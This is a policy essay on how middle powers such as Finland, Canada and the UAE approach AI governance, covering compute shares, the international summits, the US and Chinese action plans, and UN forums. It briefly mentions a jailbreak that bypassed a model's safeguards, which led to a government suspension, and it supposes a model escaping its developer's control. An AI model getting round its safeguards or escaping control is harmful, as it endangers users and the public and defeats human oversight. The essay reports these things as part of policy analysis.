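# Middle Powers and AI Governance: Finland's Case for Cooperation over Competition or Slowdown

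## Middle powers and the choice between competing, cooperating and slowing down

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said that we can deal with artificial intelligence in three ways, by competing, cooperating or withdrawing, and that cooperating is the right one. The remark comes from Tasavallan presidentti's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish presidency's announcement of an international call for control of the most advanced AI models, which Stubb launched with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Most governments face some version of this choice. Nearly all the companies that build such models are headquartered in the United States or China. Other states buy the models or rent access to them, supply some of the parts and electricity behind them, and have little say over how fast the companies work or how carefully they test. Since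 2023 some of these states have put public money into their own AI industries, some have sought common rules, some have wanted slower development, and many have done several of these at once.

### The terms

In AI governance, a middle power is a state too weak to set the terms of the technology's development alone but able to influence them through its market, resources, expertise or coalitions. International relations scholars have never agreed on which states qualify, mostly because they apply different tests. Some rank states by population, economic output and military strength and choose the tier below the great powers. Others look at conduct and choose states that mediate, build coalitions and work through international bodies. A third group counts the states whose governments call themselves middle powers, as Canada's and Australia's have for decades. Finland, with fewer than six million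 people, is too small to qualify by size but does well when judged by conduct.

AI complicates this further, since a country's size is a poor guide to its AI capacity. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* uses "middle powers" for countries that host data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and India. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, uses the term for countries that want a say in AI standards but lack the computing power to build rival models. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, prefers "bridge powers". Its *AI Preparedness* lists Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, though India, with 1.4 billion people and nuclear weapons, looks like a middle power only in AI.

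A country's place in the AI supply chain looks different depending on whether one counts its companies or the activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 137 elements and record which positions each country holds. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions, but activity on Swiss soil accounts for only one. In Vietnam, local firms account for one position and activity on its territory for four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a headquarters nor a factory gives a government control by itself.

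A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a country can match the best model of two years ago and still have no frontier developer. Compute means the specialised chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train models and run them for customers. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

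"Sovereign AI" is the hardest of these terms to define. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, acknowledges in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* that there is no consensus definition. Its own index counts government-backed projects with an explicit national strategic purpose and substantial public investment in domestic compute, models or data. These criteria cover intent and money, but a stricter test asks whether a state, or partners it trusts, could keep the system running if a foreign supplier or government cut off access. Many projects could meet the CNAS criteria and fail the stricter test, since about half of the 185 projects in the index involve an American company.

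### Who has the compute and the developers

In September 2026, Miailhe wrote, without citing a source, that the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent. The first two figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiled a dataset of about 500 large AI systems from company announcements and other public records. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the dataset, reported the same two shares for May 2025 and described Germany, Japan and France as marginal. The EU figure probably has the same origin. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a Federal Reserve note, used Epoch's data up to July 2025 and put the shares at 74 per cent for the United States, 14 per cent for China and 4.8 per cent for the EU, which leaves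 about 7 per cent for all other countries.

The familiar split describes the middle of 2025 and rests on a dataset that covers an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though Pilz and colleagues think its overall distribution is broadly representative. The data are weakest for China. Haag calls the indicators of China's high-end compute unreliable, partly because they may miss smuggled chips.

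A newer estimate uses a different method, working out national shares from customs records and domestic production. Epoch AI published it on 27 October 2026, according to the group's *Geopolitics of AI*. It puts 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The American share is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that plots the same data, gives annual shares of 60 to 63 per cent for 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent for 2025 and 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. China's share is higher by number of chips, at around 18 per cent, but its chips are weaker on average.

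There is less evidence for the EU's share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes it is now roughly 5 per cent, down from the 6 to 7 per cent analysts reported for early 2025, and CFG also uses 5 per cent. Both 5 per cent figures are working assumptions more than new measurements.

Epoch's October figures leave about 18 per cent for the EU and all other countries together, more than the older data did, but this should not reassure middle powers much. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies, and attributes this to demand that used to go to China. A Chinese company may be renting a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

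Ownership of AI compute is more lopsided than its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share held by Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips. American companies run 87 of the world's AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to an Oxford University count cited in GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*.

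Only a few companies develop leading AI models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers, all American: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Its median estimates for December 2025 range from 1.74 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI to 615,000 at SpaceXAI and total about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. If the two estimates are comparable, these five companies use more than a third of the world's AI compute. CNAS finds that American and Chinese companies have built virtually all of the top-ranked models, and Keynes, in *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, counts one European model among the top 64.

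### What each stance asks of a state

Few governments can afford to compete at the frontier of AI. The largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, held 200,000 chips worth about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power. Pilz and colleagues calculate that, if trends continue, the leading system of 2030 will cost $200 billion, well over half of Finland's annual economic output, and need nine gigawatts. Even the EU as a whole would struggle to compete. GZERO Media cites an estimate by the Center for European Policy Analysis that sovereignty in cloud computing and AI could cost Europe close to $600 billion over ten years, about 30 per cent of the EU budget for the period. Keynes mentions a proposal to spend roughly €800 billion over three years on a European frontier model, but treats the idea as unrealistic. In practice, middle powers compete only in parts of the industry, such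 as data centres, models for their own languages, and applications.

Cooperation is far cheaper, but it requires technical expertise and the consent of the states and companies that have the models. A government that wants to help set safety standards needs officials who can judge a test of a model, and preferably run one. CFG therefore urges European governments to hire AI experts at close to industry pay and to fund safety research, arguing that influence over standards depends on technical credibility. Consent is harder to get, and without it a hundred smaller states could sign a rule on frontier models and not change how anybody trains one. AP's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that when the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for common guardrails in September 2026, he addressed the countries with "the highest capacity in the frontiers of AI".

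The third stance covers both withdrawal and slowdown. Stubb's verb, *vetäytyä*, means to withdraw or pull back. A government can do that alone, for example by keeping AI out of its schools and ministries, but frontier development will continue as before. A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace of that development, ranging from a delay to one model to a general pause. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, asked for a slower pace in September 2026. Unlike Amodei, Stubb has no frontier developer to slow down. A middle power can argue for a slowdown, vote for one, or in a few cases withhold something that developers need. All of this is diplomacy, so for such a state slowing down depends on other people's decisions even more than cooperation does.

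### Partners and pace

Competing, cooperating and slowing down can overlap because they involve two separate choices. The first is whether a state works alone, with a group of friendly states, or with everyone, including the United States and China. The second is how fast frontier development should go. A state that chooses to cooperate still has to decide what pace to support, and one that supports a slowdown can pursue it with or without partners. Competing usually means going fast and alone, though it need not.

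The two leaders who launched the September call illustrate the difference. Stubb's sentence about the three options concerns partners. In the same announcement, Støre added the condition that the most advanced models must be developed at a speed that lets people keep control of them. This falls short of a demand to slow down, since a government could hold that the present speed already meets the condition.

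The combinations that governments and their advisers propose make more sense once these questions are considered separately. Miailhe wants states to cooperate in order to slow down, which would give them time to build checks against secret development, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, and shared monitoring of incidents. In the same article, Miailhe also asks middle powers to pool their research institutions and computing budgets, so the proposal involves building as well as slowing down. CFG includes negotiated pauses in one of its five scenarios for AI, but warns that a pause could break down into secret development and lost trust.

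France's president, Emmanuel Macron, has proposed cooperation for nearly the opposite purpose. GZERO Media reports that in September 2026 he invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and investment so that the world depends less on the two leading countries. Under this proposal, the members would compete as a group, and no country would be required to slow its AI development.

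States also compete in infrastructure while they cooperate on safety. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed sovereign AI investment in CNAS's index, and the Emirates also joined the Finnish and Norwegian call. CFG recommends this mixture to Europe, which it says should build capacity, defend against dependence and lead on global rules at once. It argues that each part needs the others, because Europe needs economic strength to pay for sovereignty, and needs sovereignty to have much claim to lead. CFG's scheme doesn't remove the tension between competing and cooperating, since each new national data centre adds, if only slightly, to the race that the safety talks are meant to restrain.

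### Why small states favour rules, and what they risk

Small states favored rules and institutions long before AI. When two governments bargain, the stronger one can usually wait longer and loses less by walking away. Under a common rule, a small state can cite the same text as a large one, often has an equal vote, and has a forum for complaints. Institutions also let governments share costs, which matters in AI because few could afford to test every new model themselves. In Riga in 2025, Stubb and Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, took a modest form of this position by advising small countries to look for niches and cooperate, according to The Baltic Times' *In AI age governments must maintain their agency*.

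Another, less flattering explanation is that Finland has no frontier training to restrain, so it would give up almost nothing by accepting limits. The United States would give up part of its lead, and American officials will almost certainly notice the difference. Not all small states behave like Finland, since one with cheap energy or a good location may get more from a private deal with a major power than from a treaty.

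Each stance carries a different mix of dependence, exclusion and danger from abroad. States compete to escape dependence, but CNAS observes that a national data centre mostly shifts it from one layer of American technology to another. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. A state that relies on cooperation remains just as dependent during negotiations. CFG describes a future in which a few dominant providers restrict access to their models or demand concessions for it, and a safety agreement alone would not prevent that.

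A country that withdraws would be excluded from AI's benefits, leaving its hospitals, firms and researchers with worse tools than their neighbours have. An international slowdown could also exclude countries, though less obviously, if it kept the American companies in front and forbade everyone else to catch up. Cooperation carries the same risk where its rules restrict the spread of capable models. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* reports that Guterres told the General Assembly that AI governance must not leave developing countries without the technology's benefits, and he seems to have had this risk in mind.

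AI accidents and misuse abroad threaten a state whichever of these policies it chooses. A model that escapes its developer's control in California, or that a criminal uses to attack a power grid, can do harm in Finland whether Finland has built data centres, signed declarations or banned chatbots. Finland can buy some protection, such as better cyber defence. But making the model safer before release is up to the developer and the governments with authority over it, and Finland can influence them only through agreements, or through EU law when the company wants to sell in Europe.

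## 2023 to 2025: from joint summits to rival American and Chinese programmes

Governments first agreed on a common text about frontier AI in November 2023, when 28 countries, including Britain as host, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both took part. So did Ireland, Switzerland, Chile, Kenya, Rwanda and Singapore, none of which had a frontier developer. Finland and Norway did not take part, though Finland, unlike Norway, belongs to the EU and could regard itself as represented by it.

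### Bletchley and Seoul

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, the participants agreed that the most capable general-purpose models pose distinct risks, through deliberate misuse or because people fail to keep control of them. They wrote that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic", and they were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They gave developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They said governments should build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and write national policies based on them, though these policies might differ with national circumstances and law.

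The declaration created no obligations that governments could enforce against each other, but it was still useful to small states. Both major AI powers had now acknowledged in writing that these risks are international and that states should deal with them together, and a diplomat from Rwanda or Chile could cite that acknowledgement in talks with either power.

Britain, as host, limited the meeting to 100 people from about 30 countries, mostly those with more advanced AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. New Zealand joined the declaration almost a year later, in October 2024.

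A smaller group met on the second day to discuss how governments and developers could work together on testing models. The chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies and laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and France's Mistral AI. China is not listed. Singapore, with about six million people, was by far the smallest country in the group.

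The same ten countries and the EU signed the main text of the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. Their leaders affirmed a "common dedication" to international cooperation on AI in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The next day, ministers from a wider group of 27 countries and the EU signed a second statement, as Australia's industry department records in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China did not sign either statement.

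The ministers' text was more specific. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reports that the signatories promised to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to make their testing regimes compatible. Both tasks are difficult. To set a threshold, governments have to agree on which abilities are dangerous, how to measure them, and what a developer must do when a model reaches them. In Seoul they agreed only to begin this work. Many companies went a little further by signing voluntary commitments on frontier safety, and CSIS found that many of those companies had kept to them by the next summit.

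### Safety institutes and the Forum of Small States

The governments that signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul also agreed to launch an international network of AI safety institutes, according to Computer Weekly's *10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. These government bodies evaluate advanced models, and Britain and the United States had announced theirs around the time of Bletchley. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Kenya and Singapore among its ten founding members.

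For a small country, the network was probably the most practical result of the two summits. One institute with a few dozen staff cannot test every new model, but several can divide the work, compare methods and learn from the British and American teams, which had the best access to the developers. To join, a government needed an institute, or something like one, and qualified staff, which ruled out most countries. The network also had no power to make a company hand over a model.

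Singapore worked with the excluded states too. In 1992 it had founded the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the United Nations that now has more than 100 members, mostly countries with fewer than ten million people. In September 2024, in New York, Singapore and Rwanda launched an AI Playbook for Small States, a guide to adopting AI for governments with small budgets and few specialists. It draws on what the forum's members had learned about national strategies, skills, infrastructure and safe use. In 2024 the small states had no common proposal for the separate problem of restraining frontier developers.

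### The break in Paris

France hosted the third summit, which it called the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025. Over 1,000 people attended, including officials from more than 100 countries. The meeting differed in character from the first two. Macron used it to attract investment, and France announced commitments of more than €109 billion.

The concluding statement is mainly about access and development. Its six priorities include narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, protecting jobs and making AI environmentally sustainable (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories set up observatories to study AI's effects on work and welcomed another on its energy use. They praise the earlier summits in one short paragraph and do not use the word "frontier". A footnote in Digital Watch's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for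 People and the Planet* (2025) lists Finland as a founder of a platform for public-interest AI, along with Kenya, Chile, India and five others.

Counts of the signatories vary. The Canadian copy lists 60 (58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission), while CSIS gives 61. The Digital Watch copy lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia.

| Text | Date | Signatories | United States | China | Finland | Norway |
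|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Through the EU | No |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Through the EU | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Through the EU | No |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

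Finland and Norway thus first signed one of these texts in their own names after the focus had moved away from the models they would ask the world to control nineteen months after signing. Others noticed the change at the time. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, urged countries not to sign because it found the statement too vague, and Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

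The United States refused to sign and, the Law Gazette noted, declined to give its reasons. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), a transcript of the vice president's speech, gives a fuller account of the administration's thinking. Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He said the United States would remain the leader in AI and wanted to be the "partner of choice" for other countries, but that partnership required international rules that encourage AI rather than strangle it. He said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments might tighten regulation of American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He also warned about China,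 and DW quotes him as saying that a country which takes cheap technology from authoritarian suppliers is chaining itself to a master who will seize its information infrastructure.

Britain also refused to sign. The government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. Five months later, a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated this almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

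Not everybody believed this explanation. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell what the government objected to. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Britain did rename its safety institute the AI Security Institute within days, so its interest in security was real. But the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had written and signed, is no clearer about global governance, and the summits had always been confined to civil uses of AI. The stated reason is plausible but does not quite explain the refusal. A wish to stay on good terms with Washington would explain the rest, though nobody has produced direct evidence of it.

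The smaller states now belonged to a larger group with less influence over frontier developers. Dozens of governments had joined, but the United States, which has authority over most of those companies, had stayed out. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits, though India hosted the next one in February 2026.

### The American programme

President Trump launched *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025 as a road map for winning what it calls "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Two of its three parts are domestic, calling for less regulation and for more data centres, electricity and chip factories, while the third covers relations with other countries.

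In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of rules on which countries could obtain advanced chips and how many. Allies protested, and President Trump later rescinded it. CNAS (2025) observed that the new approach relied less on restricting American technology and more on selling it.

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends that the United States export its "full AI technology stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". The stated reason is that countries unable to buy American systems will turn to America's rivals. The quotations come from the unofficial full text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies.

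On the same day, Trump signed an executive order to put this into practice, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). Under the order, groups of companies propose complete packages, from chips and cloud services to applications for hospitals, schools or farms. Each group must name its target countries and explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals, and those it selects get priority access to federal help, which can be loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance or feasibility studies.

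A government that could not otherwise pay for a data centre would find this attractive, because it would get working infrastructure quickly and a rich patron with an interest in the project's success. It is harder to tell from the documents what the government would give up, because the conditions are spread across several places.

Deals must meet security requirements and standards that the United States approves, and officials are to explore using location checks on advanced chips to make sure that none end up in hostile countries. Buyers may well accept these checks, since they have little reason to want their chips smuggled.

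The conditions on trade with third countries reach further. The administration wants allies to adopt American export controls and "not backfill", meaning their companies shouldn't sell to China what American companies may not. Against allies that do backfill, the plan recommends secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets Washington block sales of foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. It also recommends new controls on the component systems inside chipmaking machines. The Netherlands and Japan, which make many of these machines, would bear much of the cost whether or not they bought an American package.

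Regulation is a third drawback. The executive order directs the State Department to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" rules that suit American systems, and to analyse foreign regulations that may hinder American sales. This is awkward for EU members because the EU's AI Act imposes duties on the companies Washington wants to promote.

The order also contains the usual clause that it creates no rights enforceable against the United States, and neither document obliges a future administration or an American company to keep a foreign buyer's system running. An imported package could therefore fail the stricter test of sovereign AI.

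Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) compares the plan's likely result with the hold that Microsoft Office gained over business software. The institute sees one opening for middle powers. The administration wants American companies to release more open models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. A British or Indian firm could build on such a model without asking permission each time or annoying Washington. A commentator at the Atlantic Council described the plan's approach to international partnerships as "all sticks, few carrots". That seems too harsh on the financing, which is an incentive, but it is fair about the export controls.

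The plan acknowledges that researchers poorly understand the inner workings of frontier systems, and it calls for work on interpretability (finding out why a model produces the output it does). It predicts that the most powerful models will pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It assigns the evaluation of those risks to CAISI, the renamed American safety institute, together with other agencies and the developers. It mentions allies in the passage on screening orders for synthetic DNA, but gives them no role in judging whether an American model is safe. Chatham House also notes that the administration does not call for global collaboration on AI safety or security.

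The administration also objected to the forums where smaller states have a voice. It accused the UN, the OECD, the G7 and others of producing too many burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, or of yielding to Chinese companies that wanted to shape surveillance standards. American diplomats were to argue there for innovation and "American values", which in effect meant that middle powers could join the alliance but Washington would set the rules.

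Cameron Kerry, in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, argued that the export programme would add "fuel to the sovereign AI fire". Some governments already worried about depending on American suppliers, and an official American document now described that dependence as a goal.

### The Chinese programme

China published its own plan three days later, on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), available on the Foreign Ministry's website, calls AI an "international public good" and appeals to all parties to develop and govern it together. Its principles include national sovereignty, fairness and open cooperation. The plan emphasises solidarity rather than the race Trump's officials had written about, although China was plainly competing as well.

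The plan has 13 points, and its offer to smaller states is mostly for developing countries. It calls on leading AI countries to help them with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training, data sets and the mutual recognition of safety assessments. It also calls for cross-border open-source communities and fewer barriers to technology. The call for fewer barriers is almost certainly aimed at American export controls, so a government that endorses the plan lends some support to China's case against them.

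Open models were the most concrete part of the offer, because they already existed. Chatham House wrote in July 2025 that Chinese systems such as Qwen and DeepSeek were the basis of much academic research and commercial use around the world. A country can download and run them on its own servers, so no one in Beijing can switch them off. But it still needs chips to run them, and it must trust models whose training it did not observe.

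Unlike the American documents, the Chinese plan contains no demands for export controls and no threats of tariffs. It also has no budget, deadlines or procedure by which a country could apply for anything, and most of its sentences begin with some version of "we need to". What a country would have to give up in return is therefore hard to state in advance and would depend on the individual deal. A country that took Chinese data centres, standards and training would come to depend on Chinese suppliers much as an American customer depends on Nvidia, and might also lose access to American technology. The plan offers even less to Finland and other rich small states, since they are not candidates for development aid.

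The plan goes further than the American one on international cooperation. Its point on safety covers risk assessment, a tiered system of controls, testing, information sharing and emergency response. But the plan does not single out the most capable models or specify who would check a Chinese developer's work. Respect for sovereignty, which small states generally like, could be used to argue against letting foreign inspectors in.

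At the same conference, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* describes the organisation's aims as collaboration, innovation and inclusivity. China later suggested basing it in Shanghai. A small state that joined might gain a seat and a vote in a body that shares out technology, but it would risk appearing to side with China, especially if few Western countries joined. The proposal is also in some tension with the action plan, in which China calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance.

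China continued with both. In July 2026 its economic planning agency and other departments issued a further plan. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), the plan covers eight areas, including better access to computing power, which most smaller states lack. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* concluded from that summer's meetings that China aims to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance.

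### The United Nations track

Unlike either national programme, the UN offered small states a forum in which they were full members from the start. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on its governance. The General Assembly created both with resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, about a month after the two national plans. No state insisted on a vote, but a state can join a consensus without being enthusiastic, and the United States had just listed the UN among the bodies whose AI work it distrusted.

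The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from different regions and disciplines, who report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting, open to all UN members, where governments discuss AI governance with companies, researchers and civil society. Neither can make rules. At the launch in September 2025, the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said that the Dialogue should give every country, "large and small", a voice in shaping the technology (Baerbock, 2025, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*).

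A panel like this matters more to Finland or El Salvador than to the United States. American officials can ask their own institute or the companies what a new model can do. A foreign ministry with two people working on AI has to rely on other people's assessments, and a report by independent scientists is a better source than a developer's press release. However, the experts depend on what companies disclose, and an annual report will always be some months behind the newest models.

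Two small states, El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 163 countries sent delegations, nearly six times as many as at Bletchley. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, El Salvador's co-chair spoke of member states "eager to finally have a say".

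The Panel presented a preliminary report on the first day. According to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, both the scientists and the delegates saw a widening gap between what AI can do and the methods available to manage its risks, and they worried that regions were adopting incompatible rules. Secretary-General Guterres was blunter, saying that an experiment was under way on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent", as quoted in United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*.

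IISD, a sustainable development institute, lists Guterres's four priorities for the meeting as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. In a keynote summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*, the secretary-general also asked for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in poorer countries, which is less than half the cost of the chips alone in xAI's Colossus.

The Geneva meeting produced a summary by the co-chairs rather than a text negotiated by governments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence". Delegates broadly agreed that AI could help development if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity; that divides in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits; that human rights, especially the protection of children, must count at every stage; and that no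 government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Of Guterres's four priorities, the list fully covers capacity but omits red lines. It also includes no agreement on testing or limiting frontier models.

It is hard to blame the co-chairs, because most of the 163 delegations came from countries whose immediate problem is too little AI, and they used their first say in the matter to ask for more. A forum with universal membership will reflect that priority. It could also ask the two countries that host the frontier developers for a commitment, but had no other way to get one. The few small states at Bletchley had no vote on the guest list, but they did get a sentence about catastrophic harm into a declaration that the United States and China signed.

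The Dialogue next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Governments that wanted action on frontier models in 2026 faced a ten-month wait for that meeting.

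## 2025 to mid-2026: smaller states build their own AI capacity and begin to pool it

In January 2026, six months before the Geneva Dialogue, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should stop waiting for the old rules-based order to return. Only one sentence of the foreign policy he set out in *Davos 2026* (Carney, 2026) dealt with AI. In it, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers". The hegemons are the United States and China, and the hyperscalers are the companies with the largest cloud data centres, most of them American.

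Carney used the rest of the speech to explain why he thought the choice was a bad one. He argued that great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, so other countries were right to want more autonomy. But if each built its own fortress, all would end up poorer, so he wanted them to share the cost through coalitions that varied by issue. He said that a middle power bargaining alone with a hegemon does so from weakness and ends up competing with its neighbours to be the most accommodating. He called Canada's approach "value-based realism", a term he borrowed from Finland's President Stubb.

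### Losing access to American models

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to vetted institutions, which were to repair the flaws before criminals found them. Canada, the EU and Japan were among those that asked for access because they feared attacks on their financial systems, according to *Carney's Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI*, Bloomberg's survey of government strategies on three continents (Crawford, Van Oosterom et al., 2026). Anthropic, a private company, was therefore deciding which foreign governments could use the best tool for defending their banks.

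Two months later, on 12 June, the American government made a decision of that kind itself, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, Americans included, and left its older models running. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It considered the jailbreak narrow and not a reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

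Britain and the EU asked for exemptions. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* mentions reports that the US would refuse Britain's request. It also mentions talks with EU officials about a "trusted partner" scheme, to which the US had not committed. European politicians who agree on little else called for sovereign AI, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

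Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and it restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The EU's cybersecurity agency did not receive Mythos 5 until September, more than three months after Anthropic first offered access, and did not get the newer version 5.1, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Britain's institute, one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, did not get version 5.1 either.

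The order was probably not aimed at allies. *The Anthropic episode*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes it as a safety intervention for which officials used export controls, the wrong tool but the only one they had. Anton Leicht, a policy writer who works with the Carnegie Endowment, agrees that the harm to foreigners was incidental, and finds this more worrying than hostility. An ally can negotiate over a measure directed at it, but has little to offer an administration that wasn't thinking about it. After June, Carney's two alternatives also looked less separate than they had in Davos, because a country that relies on an American company also relies on the American government.

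### Five programmes compared

Dependence on foreign suppliers can cause harm quickly or slowly. A model that runs on a foreign company's servers can become unavailable within hours, as Fable 5 did. A data centre full of purchased processors would keep working for years after an embargo, but its owner would fall steadily behind. An open model is safer still, although its licence may forbid certain uses. None of the programmes in the table has a domestic supply of leading AI processors, but they differ a good deal in how much they depend on foreign suppliers for the layers above and below the processors.

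| Programme | Money | Compute | Owner or operator | Mostly under own control | Mostly foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Over C$2 billion in the 2026 strategy; up to C$1.6 billion for Cohere | 850 MW proposed by 2030, plus a public supercomputer | Canadian companies; the state | Electricity, research, Cohere's models | Processors, most cloud services |
| EU gigafactories | About €20 billion | Five sites with at least 100,000 chips each | Public-private groups | Sites, law, allocation of computing time | Processors |
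| United Arab Emirates | State-linked funds; no single budget | 1 GW planned at Stargate UAE | G42 builds; OpenAI and Oracle operate | Capital, energy, Falcon models | Processors, operators |
| South Korea | 9.9 trillion won in 2026 | Over 260,000 Nvidia processors promised | The state and large companies | Memory chips, industrial uses, some models | Processors |
| India | About $1.2 billion over five years | About 38,000 subsidised chips | Private providers | Data, language models, public services | Processors |

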